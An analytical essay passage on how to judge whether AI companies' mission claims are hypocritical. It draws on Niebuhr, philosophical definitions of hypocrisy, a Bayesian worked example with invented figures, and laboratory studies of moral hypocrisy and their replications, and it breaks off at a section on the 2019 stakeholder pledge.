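Niebuhr was less sure about Ford's sincerity than about the wages Ford paid. In the 1926 article he wrote that it was hard to tell whether Ford was shrewdly exploiting a gullible public or deceiving himself. He guessed that Ford was at least as naive as he was shrewd, and that Ford believed some of his own humanitarian claims.

Niebuhr's 1927 diary entry about another Detroit businessman, whom he calls only C, shows why he only guessed. C had issued $6 million in new stock, and Niebuhr reckoned he would pocket at least $5 million of it. When his workers asked for higher wages, C could then show that the stock was earning only a small dividend. He also gave large sums to churches, which praised him for it. Niebuhr could not tell whether C really thought himself a Christian or secretly despised the people who flattered him, and he wasn't sure which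 would be worse.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour here. A cynical C would give to churches to improve his reputation, and a self-deceived C would give because it made him feel like a good man. His workers would be equally badly off either way. The two explanations also predict the same publicity from Ford and, for the most part, the same policy from McKinley. The Senate vote of 1899 and the layoffs of 1927 show which consideration won when keeping a principle required a sacrifice, but a person can sincerely hold a principle and still give it up when the sacrifice is large.

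Niebuhr was better able to judge whether people were sincere when he saw how they behaved in an argument. In 1927 a committee of Detroit businessmen who wanted compulsory military training in schools invited him and six other clergymen to lunch to discuss it. The clergy's refusal to agree seemed to bewilder the businessmen, and Niebuhr thought they sincerely believed they were morally in the right. Shortly before, the same group had tried to keep labour speakers out of the city's pulpits, using their influence without offering any discussion. Niebuhr took this to mean that they knew what they were protecting. His inference isn't certain, because people may also avoid an argument when they think the other side is dangerous. But it rests on a difference in how the same men acted in two disputes, which a flattering speech could not have produced.

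## What would count as evidence of hypocrisy

Niebuhr called both liars and self-deceivers hypocrites. Philosophers have since tried to define hypocrisy more exactly, and they disagree about what an accuser has to prove.

### Definitions of hypocrisy

The common definition of a hypocrite as someone who says one thing and does another is too broad. Isserow and Klein (2017) point out in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that people also change their minds or give in to temptation, like the dieter who praises the Atkins diet for weeks and then eats a chocolate cake. Waldron similarly argues in *What to Tell the Axe-Man* that a politician who has given in to a temptation may know better than most why the law should restrict it. A gambling addict, for example, can argue from experience for stricter rules on casinos.

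The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes two traditions. In one, hypocrites profess principles they are not committed to, in order to mislead or manipulate others. In the other, they make exceptions for themselves to rules they apply to everyone else.

Isserow and Klein argue that hypocrisy doesn't require an intention to mislead. If it did, outsiders could seldom prove it against a company, and Niebuhr's self-deceived statesmen would not be hypocrites. A person can realise that he has been a hypocrite all his life, which would make no sense if hypocrites always knew they were hypocrites. The motive need not be selfish either. A father who lectures his children about smoking and hides his own cigarettes is a hypocrite, though he does it for their sake.

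In the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's version of the exception-seeking view, everyone has an interest in avoiding blame, and a hypocrite who blames others for what he overlooks in himself treats his own interest as more important than theirs. Isserow and Klein object that this leaves out people who praise a virtue they don't practise. The omission matters for AI companies because a mission claim mostly praises an ideal and blames nobody.

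Crisp and Cowton, in *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness*, argue that earlier writers overlooked distinct forms of hypocrisy. One form is pretending to be good, and another is complacency, in which a person professes a virtue but never asks whether he has it. They think all forms involve a failure to take morality seriously. Isserow and Klein reply that some hypocrites take it too seriously, such as the fanatic who sets a standard he can't meet. Complacency, which doesn't require a lie, is close to what Niebuhr found among comfortable people.

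Isserow and Klein define hypocrites as those who have undermined their claim to moral authority through a mismatch between their judgments and their actions. The two philosophers compare moralising to a "buy now, pay later" scheme, in which people gain esteem before they have done anything to deserve it. Hypocrites take the esteem and then don't act in a way that would justify it. This definition suits companies best, because it requires no particular motive and applies to groups as well as individuals. An AI company claims moral authority when it tells the public that it can build a dangerous technology on everyone's behalf.

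An accuser doesn't have to share the company's values to charge it with hypocrisy. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), excerpted in Nyhan's *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* (2005), the political theorist Judith Shklar says that opponents with no moral beliefs in common accuse each other of failing to live up to their own standards. Someone who thinks that nobody should build advanced AI can therefore still ask whether OpenAI keeps to its mission.

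The political theorist David Runciman separates hypocrites who know what they are doing from those who don't admit it even to themselves. According to Prospect's *To thine own self be true* (2008), he calls these first-order and second-order hypocrisy and thinks the second is worse. The reviewer, a working politician, thought knowing hypocrites did more harm, at least when they distort policies to fit a story. Runciman's reason, in a passage quoted in Philobiblon's *Reading Political Hypocrisy by David Runciman*, is that politicians who knowingly pander to voters are less likely to deceive themselves about their own characters than politicians who believe they are sincere. If he is right, a chief executive's obvious sincerity shouldn't reassure anyone very much.

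Failure, weakness and a change of mind can all look like hypocrisy at first, but what people do afterwards often shows the difference. A company that promises a cure and runs honest trials that fail has failed, but it hasn't been hypocritical. People who give in to temptation usually regret it and try again to meet their standard. People who have changed their minds say so, explain why, and stop taking credit for their old position. Hypocrites keep professing the standard and expecting admiration for it, without acknowledging that they haven't met it.

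### Whether a company can be a hypocrite

Companies as well as people can be hypocrites, according to the philosopher Philip Pettit, though a sceptic might object that a company has no mind to be insincere with. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, he defines an agent as anything that has purposes, forms reliable representations of its surroundings, and acts on them to achieve its purposes. A small robot that moves around a table setting fallen bottles upright would meet this definition, and so do corporations. Corporations can also speak for themselves, through people whom their members authorise to make commitments on their behalf.

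Pettit distinguishes three ways of speaking about one's own intentions. Someone who reports an intention can later say he misread himself or changed his mind. Someone who avows it, by saying "I'll do it" after making up his mind, can't plausibly claim to have misread himself. Someone who promises also gives up the excuse of a changed mind. By this standard, most mission claims are avowals. A company can't plausibly say it was mistaken about wanting to benefit humanity, but it can say it has changed its mind about how to do so.

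A group can also contradict itself when none of its members do. Pettit and Christian List explain how in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a company's three directors must decide whether to delay a product. Ana thinks that the risk is serious and that serious risks call for delay, so she votes to delay. Ben agrees that the risk is serious but doesn't think serious risks call for delay. Carla thinks they do, but she doesn't think this risk is serious. Ben and Carla therefore vote against delay. By two votes to one, the board finds that the risk is serious, adopts the rule that serious risks call for delay, and decides not to delay.

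A company can contradict itself even when each of its directors is consistent, and outsiders would call that hypocrisy. List and Pettit argue that a group must be able to notice and repair such contradictions to work as an agent. A single contradiction is therefore weak evidence against a company, but the evidence is stronger if the directors know about the contradiction and leave it in place.

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson thinks organisations often have good reason to leave a gap between what they say and what they do. They depend on outsiders who want incompatible things, such as high profits, many jobs and very little pollution from the same company. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he argues that an organisation can satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it decides, and a third with what it does.

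His main example is a Swedish town he calls Runtown, where voters wanted many new buildings and the town could afford one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects with a new school at the top, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. A month later they passed a budget that left it out and included four other projects. The only one the town built the following year was a new town hall.

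Brunsson does not think this requires any individual to be dishonest or inconsistent. Different departments speak to different audiences, and decisions are often compromises that nobody fully supports. He also suggests that talk can make up for action in the opposite direction, which would explain why socialist governments seem to find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages. On this view, an organisation may talk most about a value when it is acting against it. Brunsson's evidence comes mainly from Swedish local government, where representing conflicting interests is part of the job, so it may apply less well to a company with a powerful chief executive.

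Brunsson's later work is no more critical of hypocrisy. In *The Necessity of Hypocrisy*, Brunsson and Grothe-Hammer (2025) describe organisational hypocrisy as normal and often unavoidable, and say that it can help to maintain norms and sometimes make real change easier. For example, a company that keeps talking about safety while it cuts corners at least gives its safety staff statements they can quote.

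### Four readings of a mission claim

There are four main explanations of why a company says that it exists to benefit humanity. Its leaders may be deliberately deceiving people. They may be deceiving themselves. They may sincerely have the aim but give way under pressure from investors or competitors. Or the company's interest and the public's may really overlap, so that it can serve both. These four readings lead to different expectations:

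| Reading | What leaders say in private | What they do when mission and interest conflict | How they respond to a request for a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | They treat the mission as publicity | They follow the company's interest unless exposure would cost more | They refuse, or leave themselves a way out |
| Self-deception | They repeat the public claim | They follow the company's interest and find a reason why this serves the mission | They think it unnecessary, because they trust themselves |
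| Sincere aim overridden by pressure | They notice the conflict and regret it | They follow the mission when they can bear the loss | They are willing, especially if rivals must promise too |
| Real overlap | They discuss profit and public benefit together without embarrassment | They seldom face such a conflict | They agree readily, because it costs them little |

More than one reading can be true of the same company. A founder may fully believe in the mission while the sales department treats it as advertising. An overlap that was real when the company was small may also shrink as it grows. Brunsson's town is closest to the reading in which pressure overrides a sincere aim, except that the people with the aim and the people under pressure may work in different offices.

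A company that regularly gave up its own interest for everyone else's would fit none of the four, but Niebuhr didn't expect any company to do that.

### Why conflict cases matter most

Suppose an AI company publishes research on making its models safer. The research helps the public, but it also attracts talented staff, reassures customers and pleases regulators, so a cynical company would publish it as readily as a sincere one. Publishing it is therefore not evidence that the company has good character or that it only wants good public relations.

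The company's behaviour can distinguish between the readings only in a conflict case, where the mission and the company's interest require different decisions. That is why Ford's 1927 layoffs revealed more about his motives than the five-dollar day had.

Private statements such as memos can show that an executive is lying even when his conduct looks innocent. But the most useful memos still tend to be about conflicts between profit and principle. When both favor the same decision, a dishonest executive has little reason to write down which one he cares about.

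It is often hard to tell whether a decision is a conflict case. A company might turn down a profitable contract because it expects the refusal to win more business elsewhere. Its leaders might also have missed a conflict that is obvious to outsiders, in which case their choice reflects what they noticed more than what they prioritize. And a company can nearly always argue that it must make money now to do good later. That argument is sometimes correct, but if a company accepts it every time, no decision will count as a conflict case.

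### A worked example with invented figures

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, describes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false. In symbols, with H for hypocrisy, S for sincerity and E for the evidence:

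P(H | E) / P(S | E) = P(H) / P(S) × P(E | H) / P(E | S)

In this section, hypocrisy includes both deliberate deception and self-deception. A company counts as sincere if it means to benefit humanity but pressure overrides that aim, or if its interests really do overlap with humanity's. All the figures below are invented.

An observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a company is hypocritical. The company then drops a safety promise that had become expensive. The observer thinks a hypocritical company would do this with probability 0.5 and a sincere one with probability 0.3, because sincere companies also break promises under pressure. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, so the odds rise to about 1.67 to 1 and the probability of hypocrisy rises from 50% to 62.5%.

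Later the company gives an outside body the power to block its products. The observer puts the probability of this at 0.1 for a hypocritical company and 0.4 for a sincere one, a ratio of 0.25. Multiplying the earlier odds of hypocrisy, 1.67 to 1, by 0.25 gives odds of about 0.42 to 1, or a probability of about 29%.

In this example, the broken promise changed the observer's view less than the loss of control did, because sincere companies break promises nearly as often as hypocritical ones. Accusers often ask only whether a hypocrite would have done such a thing, but they also need to ask how often an honest company would have done it.

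The result also depends on how sure someone was of hypocrisy at the start. A follower of Niebuhr who began 90% sure would still be about 79% sure after both acts.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the first act doesn't make the second more or less likely, whether we assume the company is hypocritical or sincere. This could easily be false. Critics may have attacked the company for breaking its promise, and a hypocritical company may have created the outside body to quiet them. If that raises the probability of the second act under hypocrisy from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves its probability under sincerity unchanged, the final probability of hypocrisy is about 56% instead of 29%.

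Nobody has measured such probabilities for real companies, so the arithmetic can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is hypocritical. It is useful mainly because observers who use it have to write down what they would expect from an honest company before they conclude that a company is dishonest.

### Five tests

The four readings suggest five things to look for in a conflict case.

*Cost borne.* The simplest test is what the company gave up for its mission. The loss has to be large for a company of its size and greater than what the company expected to gain in return. A company that gives up $200 million in sales by refusing something hasn't borne a cost if it expected the refusal to bring in $400 million from admiring customers. Expectations at the time matter more than results, because a company that expected to lose money but got lucky has still shown what it was willing to lose.

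One test for hypocrisy is consistency across cases, which Niebuhr applied to American policy towards Cuba and the Philippines. It detects people who make exceptions for themselves. One can compare how a company judges its own conduct with how it judges the same conduct in a rival, or how it behaves in a market where it is weak with how it behaves where it is strong. The cases must be alike in the ways that matter. Defenders will usually find some difference, so it helps to check whether they mentioned it before they needed it as a defence.

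If executives mock the mission in private, they are probably deceiving people. If their private and public statements agree, that is evidence against deliberate deception, but it doesn't rule out self-deception, since self-deceived people say the same things in private as in public. Private memos may also not be candid, because executives may write them with a future lawsuit in mind. Since different parts of an organisation speak to different audiences, a cynical email from the sales team may not reflect what the directors think.

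*Willingness to be bound.* Pettit argues that people make their words more credible by giving up excuses for not living up to them. A company can do the same by turning an avowal into a promise that somebody else can enforce. The relevant evidence is who can enforce the promise, what the penalty is, and who can change the wording. If the company can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes, it can still excuse itself by saying it changed its mind. However, refusing to be bound isn't always a bad sign, because a rule that seems wise today could force a company to do something harmful in two years.

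*Willingness to give up control.* Giving up control means letting somebody else decide, whereas a company that accepts a rule still makes its own decisions within it. Niebuhr thought this was what dominant groups would resist most. The new decision-maker has to be independent, so it matters who appoints its members and who can dismiss them. A company may refuse for an honest reason, such as believing that the alternative is worse.

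Keeping control is much weaker evidence of hypocrisy than giving it up is of sincerity. In the invented example, a hypocritical company had a probability of 0.1 of handing control to an outside body, and a sincere one 0.4. The probabilities of keeping control are therefore 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of only 1.5. Most companies of either kind keep control, so an observer who sees one keep it should become only a little more suspicious.

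### The danger that denial counts as guilt

Niebuhr's theory can be made to fit every possible observation, so it doesn't explain any of them. If a company claims to serve humanity, a critic using the theory can say the claim disguises the company's self-interest. If the company denies being hypocritical, the critic can say it has deceived itself, and if it makes a sacrifice, the critic can say it did so for publicity.

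By Bayes' rule, if denying the charge is evidence that a company is guilty, then not denying it must be evidence that the company is innocent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99% of hypocritical companies and 95% of sincere ones would deny that their interests ever conflict with their mission. Starting from even odds, a denial raises the probability of hypocrisy to only about 51%, while a frank admission lowers it to about 17%. Since nearly everyone denies such charges, a denial should hardly change anyone's opinion.

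Specific accusations can fail, too. Some critics say that AI companies warn about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from more immediate harms, or to win regulations that keep out competitors. Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that many of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The critics would have a much better case if the warnings had started with the companies and only their employees had believed them.

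This evidence seems strong against the idea that leaders invented the danger for profit. It does much less to support many leaders' belief that the world is safer if *they* build the technology, since they can be right about the danger and still deceive themselves about why they should be in charge of it.

Niebuhr's general claim that every powerful group is hypocritical to some degree remains very hard to refute. It is best treated as a reason to start out suspicious, and shouldn't be counted again as evidence in each new case.

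### The accuser's own interests

Accusers of AI companies also have interests. Competitors want customers, governments want control, and journalists want readers. *Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan, 2023) cites psychological research suggesting that people see hypocrisy in their enemies much more readily than in their friends. It also repeats Runciman's remark about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought he couldn't stand Presbyterians because they were hypocrites, when his dislike may equally have led him to see them that way.

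The same conduct can support opposite conclusions about a person's sincerity. O'Brien and Whelan discuss Larry Craig, an American senator who had backed anti-gay measures and was caught soliciting sex in a men's bathroom. His supporters could conclude that he believed in a principle and struggled to keep it, while his critics could take the incident as proof that he had never meant it.

Niebuhr had blind spots of his own, as James Cone, a founder of Black liberation theology who taught for decades at Niebuhr's old seminary, argued in *The Cross and the Lynching Tree* (2011). Niebuhr wrote constantly about the cross but very little about lynching, the public torture and murder of Black Americans in his own country and lifetime. Cone thought the resemblance between the two should have been obvious to him. He also criticised Niebuhr for counselling patience over school desegregation. When Martin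 Luther King Jr. asked Niebuhr to sign a petition urging President Eisenhower to protect Black children in newly integrated Southern schools, Niebuhr declined because he thought such pressure would do more harm than good.

In *Moral Man*, Niebuhr wrote that white Americans would not grant Black Americans equality unless forced to, and he recommended boycotts and other nonviolent pressure. Two decades later he found reasons for delay himself, although he understood in theory how comfortable groups do this. Ignorance about race therefore doesn't fully explain his position. This is embarrassing for him, but it supports his theory, which predicts such behaviour.

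Accusations from interested people can still be true. Storey's question about Cuba and the Philippines would have been just as good if a Spanish diplomat had asked it. An accuser's interest is a reason to check which cases he chose and what he left out. Another useful check is to decide how much an act should count before learning which company did it. Anyone who thinks a broken promise is damning at OpenAI and understandable at Anthropic, or the reverse, should be able to explain how the two cases differ.

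O'Brien and Whelan also complain that charges of hypocrisy attack a speaker's right to be heard and ignore whether the speaker is correct. A socialist who eats caviar may still be right about socialism. Their warning is fair for most political argument. But when a company asks the public to trust it with unusual power because it will use that power for everyone's benefit, it is partly claiming to be trustworthy, so evidence about hypocrisy bears directly on whether its claim is true.

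### Why motives matter less than rules and results

People whom a company harms have little reason to care whether its founders meant well. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argues that technology executives such as OpenAI's Altman benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Shklar would probably have agreed that harm matters more than good intentions. According to Times Higher Education, she ranked cruelty as the worst of the vices and thought it unwise for a liberal democracy to try to abolish hypocrisy, which allows people to play different roles.

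Concentrating on hypocrisy can also reward the wrong companies, because the easiest way to avoid the charge is to promise nothing. O'Brien and Whelan note that many democracies fall short of what they say about human rights, and that it would be worse if they stopped saying it. Similarly, an AI company with high ambitions might fail several tests of hypocrisy that a less careful company could never fail because it claims no mission.

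Much of this objection is correct, and lawmakers don't need to settle a founder's motives before writing a safety law. Motives still matter where rules leave a company free to choose, as the rules for public benefit corporations largely do, and where the results are too far in the future to inspect.

The four readings also call for different remedies. Penalties for false statements can deter a liar, but they do little about leaders who believe what they say. Self-deceived leaders need outsiders with the power to overrule them. A company that sincerely wants to be careful but fears its rivals may welcome a rule that binds them all. Publicly shaming that company alone could drive its customers to a worse competitor.

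## Laboratory experiments on moral hypocrisy

Since the 1990s, several psychologists have tested whether people want credit for fairness without making the sacrifices it requires, a habit that Niebuhr thought groups amplify. The decisions they study are much smaller than the annexation of the Philippines, but they can be repeated with one condition changed, which is impossible with a historical event.

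### Batson's coin

*In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by the psychologist Daniel Batson, reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates, each of whom had to assign one task to herself and another to a stranger. Sie (2015) describes the set-up in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*. One task was easy and earned a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The experimenters told each participant that the stranger would never learn that anyone had made a choice, then left her alone to decide.

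In the first study, 16 of 20 women took the better task. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average, while the four who took the dull task averaged 8.4.

Batson then added a coin that participants could flip or ignore. The experimenters told them that earlier volunteers had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance. Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin. Nine of those ten ended up with the better task, as did nine of the ten who ignored the coin.

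The coin separates people who want to be fair from those who only want to look fair, because participants give something up only if they obey the coin after losing. A participant who cares only about the raffle ticket has no reason to flip. One who wants to be fair will flip and accept the result, so about half of such people should get the dull task. One who only wants to look fair will also flip, but will keep the better task either way. Of the ten people who flipped, only one took the dull task. A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten people only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). About five should have lost, so probably around four ignored the result or flipped again.

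The women who flipped also rated their choice as much more moral, giving it an average of 7.11, against 3.56 among those who hadn't flipped, although both groups had treated the stranger equally badly.

Perhaps participants who won the coin flip honestly had raised that average. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), tested this by secretly watching participants flip. According to Sie, those who flipped, lost and took the better task anyway rated themselves at 5.56, while those who took it without flipping rated themselves at 3.89. So flipping the coin made even those who cheated feel better about themselves, though less than the earlier average suggested.

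When Batson told participants that the stranger would find out how they had decided, the share who flipped the coin rose to 80%, but just as many as before ended up with the better task. When the worse task carried a risk of electric shocks, the share fell to 30%, and everyone who flipped still got the better task.

### What the mirror changed

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, asked how participants who cheated could still feel moral. They might have left it unclear what heads meant before flipping the coin, then told themselves afterwards that it had meant the good task. Or they might have avoided comparing what they did with what they thought was right.

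The researchers tested the first explanation by labelling the sides of the coin so that nobody could misunderstand the result, but participants still favoured themselves. They tested the second by putting a mirror in front of participants, because earlier work had found that people who can see themselves pay more attention to their own standards and cheat less. With the mirror, participants who flipped the coin got the better task half the time, as expected from a fair coin. Among those who didn't flip, the share taking the better task fell to 62%.

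In a third study, the experimenters didn't mention any standard of fairness before the choice. The mirror no longer made people behave better, but instead made them adjust their standards. Four participants said that the most moral thing to do was to give themselves the better task, an answer nobody had given in the earlier studies.

This resembles Niebuhr's complaint that dominant groups invent moral theories to fit what they already have. It also suggests that scrutiny works better on people who have stated a standard before they know what they would lose by following it. *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game* describes a related habit. When fairness and truthfulness conflicted in its experiment, participants tended to follow whichever principle paid them more.

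### Whether participants fooled themselves

Batson's results fit self-deception well, but some later evidence looks more like planning. *Moral hypocrisy* (Lonnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz, 2014) studied 256 people using a game in which one player divides money with another who has no say. Players agreed to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who checks for a loophole before agreeing to be fair probably has some idea that she will use it. This is evidence against innocent confusion, though not clearly against Niebuhr, who thought self-deceivers half know what they are doing.

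The philosopher Joshua May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, draws a kinder conclusion from Batson's studies. Participants flipped the coin even though they believed nobody would know how they had decided. May argues that only people who care about being moral need to persuade themselves that they have been. In his view, they have mixed motives, and they rationalise their cheating because they have a conscience. Batson allowed for something similar in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), where he and Elizabeth Thompson distinguish hypocrisy from "overpowered integrity", in which people set out to be moral but abandon the attempt once they see what they would have to give up. This is close to the reading of a mission claim as a sincere aim overridden by pressure.

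Sie doubts that the participants did anything wrong. She imagines two people who kneel to pick up a stranger's groceries and notice an expensive bracelet at the same moment. They seem to have an equal claim to it, but if one of them had arrived later, few people would expect the other to share. Batson's participants had some reason to think that they had got there first, until the experimenter brought up fairness. They may have endorsed a principle that they don't hold in ordinary life and then felt guilty about breaking it. This is a good objection to calling the students hypocrites, but it helps an AI company much less, because the company wrote its own mission.

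The original coin studies used small groups and don't seem to have been directly replicated, but other researchers have built on the design with many more people. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, gave 1,151 participants a similar choice between tasks, with the option of using a coin or other random device to decide. They concluded that feelings of moral superiority are "about better appearances". If that is right, then, as Niebuhr also thought, a company full of people who think they are unusually ethical has no special protection against hypocrisy.

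The mirror result is less secure. *I Came, I Saw, I Helped*, a conference poster by Lewis, Elmore and colleagues (2021), found that self-aware participants were more helpful, even with less pressure to please the experimenter. But a similar finding about moral reminders failed to replicate. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that students who recalled the Ten Commandments before a test claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer problems than students who recalled ten books, apparently because the reminder made them cheat less. When many laboratories repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, they found almost no difference. Reminding people of their principles may do little unless they also have to pay attention to their own behavior.

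Outsiders don't seem to police moral hypocrisy very well. *On why hypocrisy thrives* (Lonnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz, 2015) reports four bargaining games in which one player could blame an unfair offer on a coin flip and the other could punish him. In the first three, punishment did not depend on whether anyone could verify the flip or whether the other player believed it had happened. The excuse created enough doubt to protect the player who gave it.

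### Excusing one's own group

In 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno extended this research from individuals to groups. They asked 76 participants to estimate the number of dots on a screen, then randomly labeled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". Participants later judged how fair it was to take an easy task and leave a hard one to someone else. Northeastern University (2007), where both men worked, reported that people excused this in themselves and were just as lenient toward members of their new group. Loyalty to a nation or an employer ought to have a much stronger effect than a label received minutes earlier.

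The result has not held up in that simple form. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans after publishing their analysis plan. The easy task was eight minutes of spotting differences between pictures, and the hard one was 20 minutes of logic problems. Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* explains that participants generally thought outsiders had acted about as fairly as they and their own group had. Only people who said they identified strongly with their made-up group favoured it.

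Robertson's team repeated the experiment with 606 Democrats and Republicans, and this time people did judge the other side's choices less fair, even though the tasks had nothing to do with politics. How strongly they felt about their party made no significant difference. The researchers think the two experiments differ because parties compete for power that only one can hold. *Moral Hypocrisy*, the 2007 study's entry in the research network FORRT's atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "failed". That is correct for the original finding, but when the team combined its two experiments, participants did judge their own groups to have acted more fairly than others.

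The corrected result may apply better to AI companies than the original did. Their employees chose to join, often hold shares, and compete with a few rivals for the same customers and researchers. The 2024 experiments found bias under roughly these conditions: strong attachment and direct competition. But applying the result to AI companies is a guess, because no participant in those experiments was judging an employer.

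In 2008 Valdesolo and DeSteno studied why people judge themselves more leniently than others. According to Northeastern University, they found that people react to their own unfair acts as strongly as to other people's, but then use reasoning to excuse themselves. When the researchers kept participants' minds busy with another task, the bias disappeared. This fits Niebuhr's remark about "specious proofs", and it implies that a company can't escape self-deception merely by holding longer discussions.

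People may not expect others to doubt their motives, either. In recent experiments, participants mostly thought that their own public good deeds would seem more principled to observers than a stranger's similar ones. The Detroit businessmen who were bewildered when Niebuhr and his fellow clergymen disagreed with them may have made this mistake.

### Power and double standards

Niebuhr expected people with more power to be more hypocritical. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) tested this in five experiments on Dutch students, most of them women.

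In the first experiment, 61 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Half then said whether it was acceptable to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled two dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get. If everyone was honest, the expected average was about 50 tickets. Among the students who judged, those who had recalled having power condemned overstating expenses somewhat more, but the difference was statistically weak (p = 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if power had no effect). Among those who rolled, the students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets. Different students did the judging and the rolling, and the two tasks involved different kinds of cheating, so no student broke a rule that he or she had just endorsed.

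The next three experiments, with 172 students, compared like with like. The researchers made some participants feel powerful, for example by casting them as prime minister over a civil servant in an office simulation. They then asked how acceptable a minor offence was on a scale from 1 to 9, either for the participant or for other people. These are the average ratings:

| Offence | Powerful: self | Powerful: others | Powerless: self | Powerless: others |
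|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding when late | 7.63 | 6.33 | 7.23 | 7.33 |
| Not declaring extra wages for tax | 7.57 | 6.63 | 6.84 | 7.70 |
| Keeping an abandoned stolen bike | 4.43 | 2.93 | 3.16 | 4.70 |

Powerful participants were easier on themselves than on others every time. Powerless participants showed no such bias, and in the tax and bike experiments they were harder on themselves, a pattern the researchers call "hypercrisy".

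The fifth experiment matters most for Niebuhr's theory. Some of its 105 participants recalled having power they felt entitled to, and others recalled having power they felt they didn't deserve. The experiment used the bike scenario again, and the entitled group rated the offence at 6.90 for themselves and 5.09 for others. Those with undeserved power reversed this, at 3.87 for themselves and 6.00 for others. If the reversal is real, people become hypocrites when they believe they have earned their power. A belief that one's group deserves to be in charge would then produce double standards as well as excuse them. Leaders who believe in their mission would be at more risk of hypocrisy than leaders who privately feel like impostors.

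This is the least secure evidence of all. The experiment divided its 105 participants among eight conditions, with about 13 people in each, and the entitled group's double standard was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The accepted manuscript also contains inconsistent statistics. For the bike experiment, one test implies 74 participants and another implies 42, which may be a copying error. Diederik Stapel, the second author, lost his post at Tilburg University in 2011 after admitting that he had invented data in other work. His record is a reason for caution, though not proof that these experiments are unsound. An independent replication would be unusually valuable, but none seems to exist.

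Related work gives only modest reassurance. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effects of recalling an experience of power depend on how easily the memory comes to mind, which would make such experiments hard to repeat reliably. *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, another entry in FORRT's atlas, concerns a 2009 study by Lammers, Stapel and a colleague that was only partly replicated. The replication did not find the predicted effects on how readily people pursue what they want. The 2010 paper relies on a similar idea to explain why powerful people break rules.

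### From students to companies

Students with a raffle ticket at stake are in a very different situation from a company with lawyers, investors and a written mission. Celia Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, extends the research to business with the example of Kenneth Lay, who ran the energy company Enron until its collapse in an accounting fraud. In a 2004 television interview, Lay said that nothing was more important to him than his integrity, and Moore thinks he probably felt quite sincere. That may be true, but Lay was facing criminal charges and would have said the same thing if he were lying.

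The experiments support Niebuhr's starting point. Many people will go to some trouble to look fair, to themselves as well as others, and still take the better share. His view that people judge their own side more kindly has decent support where groups compete or members care about belonging. His view that power makes hypocrisy worse has some support, but only from a single paper whose results need to be replicated.

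These experiments do not test his most distinctive claim, that groups deceive themselves more than individuals do. Batson's participants decided alone, and Valdesolo and DeSteno's participants judged one person's choice. The experiments also do not test whether thoughtful members make a group more hypocritical, or whether dominant groups give away money more readily than they give up control.

The experiments also don't show that having a noble mission makes a company behave worse. Some psychologists have thought that people feel freer to misbehave after establishing their good character. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated a well-known experiment on this idea with 932 Americans and found no consistent effect.

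An experiment on organisations would have to assign whole teams, not just individuals, to different conditions. Some teams would write a public mission before starting work and others wouldn't. Every team would then face a decision in which serving outsiders costs its members real money. Teams could use a private random device, like Batson's coin, whose result the researchers could secretly check. Comparing the teams with individuals deciding alone, with the same money at stake per person, would show whether groups behave worse. The researchers would also need to record the teams' discussions to see whether anyone noticed the conflict and what happened to the person who raised it.

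Such a study would be expensive because each team counts as one observation. Suppose 50% of individuals and 70% of teams keep the better outcome after losing the flip. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 90 individuals and 90 teams that had lost the flip. Because only about half of the teams would lose, researchers would have to start with about 180 teams, or 900 people in teams of five, even if every team agreed to use the coin. The teams would also be temporary, so members would risk little by objecting, whereas an employee who objects at work may lose a career and a large holding of shares.

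## Comparing many companies' promises with their conduct

Nobody has yet run that experiment on teams, but there is a rough substitute. In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 American companies signed the same promise to serve everyone, so researchers could compare their companies with similar ones whose chief executives had not signed.

### A promise to all stakeholders

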